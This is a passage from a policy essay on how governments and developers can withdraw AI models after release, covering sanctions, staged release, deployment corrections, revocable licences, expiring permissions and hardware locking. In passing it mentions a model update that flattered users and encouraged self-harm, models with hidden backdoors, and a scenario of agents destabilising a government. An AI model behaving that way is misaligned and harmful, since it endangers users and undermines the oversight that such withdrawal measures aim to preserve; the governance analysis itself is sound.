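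Some of the delay comes from giving honest companies time to adjust, and a government could shorten that part in an emergency. A cloud provider can close an account as soon as its lawyers agree that it must. It takes longer to get foreign governments and companies to cooperate, identify the people behind shell companies, and follow trade as it moves. The Russian figures also suggest that sanctions may be most effective in the first months, before sellers find new routes. That early period would be enough for a danger that requires only a short interruption, for example while hospitals repair their systems, but not for one that lasts as long as anyone has the weights.

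A rival government may also refuse to believe that the model is dangerous. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations about distillation and threatened countermeasures. If American officials then asked Beijing to shut down K3 for safety reasons, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the Americans of wanting to remove a cheap competitor. Beijing could also punish companies that complied, because a 2021 Chinese law allows action against those who carry out foreign sanctions on Chinese companies.

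The United States also weighs these measures against its other interests. By June 2026 a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. After a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had earlier suspended for a year its rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. If officials trade sanctions for concessions on other matters, they will find it harder to persuade anyone that a particular demand is purely about safety.

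China might agree to a withdrawal if it saw the danger for itself. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, so it may have its own reasons to control them. Criminals could also use a Chinese model against Chinese banks. American officials would have a better chance of persuading Beijing if they gave Chinese researchers a test they could repeat, and offered to withdraw any American model that failed it. But a test that proves a model can help build a weapon may also teach people how to build one with it, so the two governments would have to share evidence that each would rather keep secret.

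## Preparing a model for withdrawal before release

A developer has much more power before release than after it, because it still holds the only copy of the model. It can decide who gets the weights, what hosts have to promise and what customers will use if the model is withdrawn. Sanctions and chip controls are slow, and they hardly affect someone who already has both the weights and the chips.

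### Keeping the weights, at least at first

The most effective preparation is to keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month.

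But secrecy stops outsiders from studying the model freely and leaves customers dependent on a few companies. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, argues that governments should block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would reduce the danger. That seems a reasonable test for a government. A developer that is unsure about its own model should be more cautious, because it can still publish the weights later if it waits, but it can't withdraw them once they are published.

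A staged release gives the developer time to find problems before the model is widely available. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and to more in June, shortly before it released Fable 5 to everyone, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A developer that plans to publish weights can also start with a hosted service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for eleven days. But Moonshot had already promised a publication date, and a trial period protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the trial goes badly.

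Small trials also miss many flaws. Suppose users find a dangerous flaw on average once in a million user-days. If 50 partners each have 100 people using the model for eight weeks, that makes 280,000 user-days and a 24% chance of finding the flaw. A public hosted service with 100,000 daily users would have a 67% chance in eleven days. Trusted partners are also less likely than the public to try to misuse the model. So a developer learns most from a large hosted stage, which the developer can still end on its own.

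### Responses short of a shutdown

A developer whose only option is to shut down the model may hesitate too long, because a shutdown hurts every customer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of response that the developer of a hosted model can prepare. The last column of the table gives a later case of each.

| Response | What the developer does | Later case |
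|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks some users, or serves only those on a list | Mythos 5 returned in June 2026 for about 100 listed organisations |
| Limit access | Caps prompts, users or applications | Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions, though only because it ran short of computing power |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters answers, shortens the model's memory or limits what it does unsupervised | Fable 5's classifiers pass risky requests to an older model |
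| Restrict uses | Forbids high-stakes applications | Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons |
| Shut down | Removes the model from sale, cuts the power or destroys the files | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what evidence triggers a response, who can order it and which customers need special treatment. In one of their scenarios, a company learns that agents running on its model are trying to destabilise a small country's government. The company reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except critical customers, such as emergency services. It can do this quickly only because it listed those customers beforehand. Anthropic had no list of its users' nationalities in June 2026, so it had to cut off everybody.

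Developers have adopted these ideas unevenly. They now filter answers, ban accounts and return to older versions, but there are still no agreed triggers for withdrawing a model. Even Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale didn't include a threshold for taking a model off the market.

Like Fable 5, some earlier models were withdrawn before many products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

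The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, because a developer can't enforce most of these restrictions on someone else's machine.

### Contracts with clouds and resellers

A developer can put the duty to withdraw a model into its contracts. A useful contract would require a cloud provider to stop the model within a stated number of hours, have someone reachable at night, pass notices on to customers and let someone check that the model has stopped. Resellers would have to accept the same terms and impose them on their own customers.

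Notices can get lost along such a chain. Suppose a developer notifies a cloud, which notifies a reseller, which notifies a software company. If the cloud, the reseller and the software company each have a 90% chance of passing the notice on within a day, the software company's customers have a 73% chance of getting it. A hosted model stops whether or not customers have heard, so a lost notice affects how well they cope. With an open-weight model, a host that never gets the notice keeps running its copy.

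After the June shutdown, the research firm Forrester advised its clients to ask suppliers for a list of the AI models inside their products. Forrester's *Total Recall* presents this list as a way to prepare for sudden outages, but it would also help with withdrawals. With the list, a hospital could check at once whether its patient-sorting software used the model named in a withdrawal notice.

Existing contracts seem to protect providers better than customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers have broad terms allowing suspension for regulatory reasons. Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues at the research firm Gartner add in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) that most business agreements did not anticipate a government unilaterally suspending a model. So a provider can usually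 stop the service, but its customers may not know whether they will get a refund, a replacement or any warning.

A developer of open weights could use its contracts to build a register of large hosts. The register would need to list each host's legal name, an emergency contact, the location of its machines and the versions of the model it runs. In the earlier example, ten hosts carried 90% of a model's capacity, so ten entries would cover most of its use. But hosts that planned to ignore a withdrawal would have little reason to keep their entries accurate.

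### Licences that a developer can revoke

Open-source licences normally let people keep using software forever, as long as they follow the terms. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, propose a "Modifiable" version of these licences for AI models. It would let a developer require everyone to switch to a corrected version, add new restrictions on use, or withdraw permission to use the model.

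The developer could not use these rights to single out a competitor or to start charging for a free model. It would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability, treat all similar users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had redistributed the model would have to pass on the notice. In one example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movements to prevent workplace accidents, then learns that people are using it for mass surveillance. The developer could forbid that use with 30 days' notice. If the model turned out to have hidden malicious behaviour, the developer could revoke the licence altogether.

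This would work best on companies that already use software to check their licences. The software could flag a revoked model as it flags an outdated program with a known security hole. The company's lawyers would then want the model removed, even if its engineers did not. A criminal would ignore the notice. Thirty days is also far too long in an emergency, although the proposal lets developers set a shorter period for a more serious problem.

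Courts may decide that copyright doesn't protect model weights, because no human wrote them, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A developer would then have to rely on contract law, and somebody who got the files from a mirror may never have agreed to a contract. Hugging Face lets developers require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes. That would strengthen the contract only for people who use the official page.

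Few popular models could be withdrawn this way today. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Only 21.2% had a policy restricting their use. Chae and colleagues name no licences of the Modifiable kind.

One reason may be that users don't want to build on something they could lose. Gagnon and colleagues accept that some would avoid such models, but reply that companies increasingly design software to work with several models anyway. They also argue that revocable licences would lead some developers to publish models they would otherwise keep private. If so, these licences could increase the number of copies that nobody can physically recall, so they improve safety only for models that developers would have published without them.

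### Fallbacks and drills

A withdrawal costs less when customers can switch quickly to another model, so weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify it. For example, if a danger would cause $10 billion of harm and a withdrawal would prevent 95% of it, a withdrawal costing $100 million is worthwhile when the danger is at least 1.05% likely to be real. If good fallbacks reduce the cost to $20 million, that threshold falls to 0.21%.

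Mesaglio and colleagues advise companies to rank the processes that use a model by how important they are, how independently the AI acts and how easily someone could undo a mistake. The company should then choose its own fallback for each process instead of accepting the provider's default, because another model may use tools differently or be less safe. Some jobs may have to "fail back" to humans, so the company needs to keep people who can still do the work.

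A fallback from the same developer is convenient but may become unavailable at the same time as the main model. Opus 4.8 was a good replacement for Fable 5 because the government's order didn't mention it. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance per year of losing its main model and the same chance of losing its fallback. If the losses are independent, it has a 0.04% chance of losing both. If both models come from one company that has a 1% chance of losing its entire range, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, which is 25 times as high.

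An untested fallback may not work, so the hospital should practise switching to it on a quiet morning. Developers could also run drills, asking each host without warning to stop a harmless test model and measuring how long it takes. After a few drills, a developer would have measured its hosts' compliance, though hosts may cooperate more readily when they have no revenue to lose.

### How the web is moving from revocation to expiry

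All the measures so far need someone to act when the danger appears, whereas permission that expires by itself does not. The companies that secure the web have decades of experience with both approaches.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs to check that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's cryptographic key. A thief who steals the secret part of that key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires or the bank has it revoked.

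Revocation takes three steps:

1. The site's owner asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate.
2. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list of revoked certificates.
3. Every visitor's browser downloads the list, or asks the authority about that one certificate, and refuses to connect if the certificate is no longer good.

The Heartbleed flaw, announced in April 2014, tested the system for replacing and revoking website certificates, because it could expose a site's secret key without leaving a trace. Owners of vulnerable sites needed to repair their software, get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old one. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, followed the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced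 only 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked only 13%.

The owners seem to have caused the delay, not the certificate authorities, which had updated over 95% of their lists within the previous day. Revocations rose as much as 40-fold after the announcement but fell sharply at weekends. Most owners who got a new certificate left the old one valid, so a thief could have kept using it. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* found that only 14% of affected sites had replaced the certificate, revoked the old one and changed the key. Another 5% had reused the old key in the new certificate. The owners were much better at repairing their software, which suggests that many did not understand why the other steps mattered.

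Browsers were also unreliable: according to *TLS hardening* (2014), many never checked whether a certificate had been revoked, and others connected anyway when they couldn't get an answer. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that mobile browsers never checked. Chrome's built-in list of revoked certificates covered only 0.35% of all revocations. If owners revoke 13% of stolen certificates and half of all browsers check, revocation protects visitors only 6.5% of the time.

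A certificate authority can become too important to punish, because revoking its certificate would invalidate every certificate it had signed and break all the websites that use them at once. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "Too-Big-to-Be-Revoked Problem". An AI model that runs in thousands of hospitals could likewise become too widely used to withdraw.

The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The schedule lowers the limit to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Hicks (2026) reports in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first reduction took effect on schedule.

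CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates, argues that revocation is unreliable because several parties have to act, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. A certificate whose key is stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. All four browser makers and 25 certificate authorities voted for the change, five authorities abstained, and none voted against.

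A thief can do a lot of damage in 24 days, so the web still needs revocation for emergencies. Expiry also fails if the owner keeps renewing with the stolen key. But frequent renewal also helps in emergencies, because owners who have to renew every few weeks will automate the process, test it with each renewal, and be able to replace a certificate quickly.

### What could expire in a model

Certificates expire reliably because the browser checks the date, and the browser's user wants to be safe from impostors. When someone runs a model on their own machine, nobody in a similar position has a reason to enforce an expiry date. A developer could put one in the file, but the operator could delete it, change the computer's clock or load the weights with a program that ignores dates. Running a model is just arithmetic on its weights, which gives the same result after the date has passed.

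So the operator has to depend on something else that expires and that it can't make for itself, such as an account, a contract or rented chips. For a hosted model, a developer could also design its software so that each cloud's copy needs a new signed permission every day. If the developer stopped signing, every copy would stop, even if someone at one of the clouds forgot to act. A cloud that wanted to keep the model running would have to break the permission system, which is harder than ignoring an emailed request to withdraw the model.

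Longer permissions keep the model available during faults but can delay its withdrawal. Suppose a cloud renews every hour, and each permission lasts 24 hours. The model could run for up to a day after a withdrawal, but the cloud could keep serving customers through a renewal fault that lasted almost a day. If permissions lasted only an hour, a short fault at the developer could stop the model in every hospital that used it. The developer could give hospitals 30-day permissions and everyone else one-day permissions, if the danger were low enough to accept the longer delay.

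Making a copy expire is much harder on hardware that the operator owns. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips. To make the model expire too, the developer could encrypt the weights and have a protected part of the chip decrypt them only while the chip held a valid licence. The operator would have to get a new licence from the developer every month, say, or the chip would stop running the model.

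Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help only in niche uses at best, because it needs specialised chips and an elaborate system to support them. It also has to stop every operator from extracting the decrypted weights, because a single operator who succeeded could publish an unencrypted copy that ran on ordinary chips and never expired. If 1,000 operators each had a 0.1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%.

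They consider two other ways to give customers part of a model. The developer could keep a few of its layers on its own server, so that the customer's copy wouldn't work without them. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Alternatively, the developer could release an encrypted model that computes on encrypted inputs only the developer can prepare. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters in practice, but K3 is at least 28,000 times larger.

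A bank might accept one of these arrangements if it wanted to keep its data in its own building and didn't mind the developer being able to turn the model off. Such an arrangement would not suit a customer that ran its own model to prevent that.

### Why operators want models nobody can withdraw

The June 2026 shutdown gave operators three reasons to want such a model, one of which is continuity. Mishcon de Reya asked companies what would happen to their critical work if a model disappeared with 48 hours' notice or less, and Fable 5's customers had received no notice. Forrester told clients to keep exploring models they could run locally, and warned that replacing an American provider with a foreign one would only exchange one government's control for another's.

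National independence is another reason. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong in the Fable affair, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if the United States turned access on and off like a light.

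These worries existed before the shutdown, which strengthened them. The European Commission had published plans to reduce its dependence on foreign technology nine days earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*. Some governments still wanted to use American models, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving "trusted partners" access to them. A switch that allies helped to control might satisfy these governments, whereas a French model would still leave Canada dependent on someone else.

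The third reason is distrust of whoever controls the switch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. It dropped the policy within about a day, according to Goldman (2026). Limiting a model's capabilities can be a sensible safety measure, but customers who discover a hidden limit will wonder what else the provider might change. Developers that want customers to accept a switch should say what it does and when they will use it.

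The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for foreign adversaries. It also ordered military contractors not to do business with the company, according to Gartner's *Anthropic-Pentagon Rift Signals a Sovereign AI Reckoning* (2026).

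In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

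A developer can withdraw a hosted model because it can change or stop the software. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier could do this during a battle. But the same argument applies to every hosted model, and a military that followed it consistently would run only copies that no outside company can reach. If one of those copies turned out to be dangerous, the public would depend on the military to stop it. The American government has used a developer's ability to shut off a model against foreigners, while treating the same ability over its own systems as a threat. Other governments could understandably reason the same way.

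### Does each shutdown make the next one weaker?

Shutdowns can drive customers to open-weight models, so each one may weaken a government's power to order the next. If each disputed shutdown drove away 10% of the remaining customers of hosted models, about 59% would be left after five.

There is little evidence yet that this is happening. Digital Today, citing a CNBC report from four days after the shutdown, wrote that companies were showing signs of changing their plans and taking more interest in models they could run themselves. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, former Commerce Department official Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Neither report includes a count of customers who switched.

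Later spending figures suggest that customers chose models mainly on price. An August news article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, reported that businesses were trying to spend less on AI and that cheap open-weight models gave them more choice. But two of the winners it named were hosted models that cost less than Fable 5. Businesses were already spending more on Anthropic's Opus 5 than on Fable 5, and OpenAI was growing quickly after launching GPT-5.6 at a much lower price. Some customers may also have chosen open weights because of the shutdown, but the price difference makes it hard to tell how many.

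A company can choose an open-weight model without running it itself. If it buys K3 from an American cloud, it still depends on a host, even if it can switch hosts easily. A bank that runs its own copy would probably stop using it if shown evidence of a backdoor. Its government might still have the bank's cooperation, but withdrawal would be slower and less certain.

One shutdown can make later ones easier. Most of the advice companies received in June was to test a second model and make their software work with both. A company that followed it would lose less in the next withdrawal and have less reason to resist. If the second model is also hosted, a government can withdraw either one with little disruption. If it is a set of downloaded weights, the government can withdraw the hosted model more easily but has one more private copy to worry about.

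The argument is strongest against shutdowns that customers consider arbitrary. Few people would object to losing a model that was hacking hospitals, and a government that published its evidence would probably scare off fewer customers than one that ordered a shutdown without explanation.

A government could count the lost trust as part of a shutdown's cost. If it expected that its power to withdraw hosted models would prevent $500 million of future harm, and that each disputed use would make that power 10% less effective, it should add $50 million to the cost of each disputed shutdown. A shutdown that prevented $200 million of expected harm could still be worthwhile, but one aimed at a jailbreak that let users do almost nothing they couldn't do with other models would not be.
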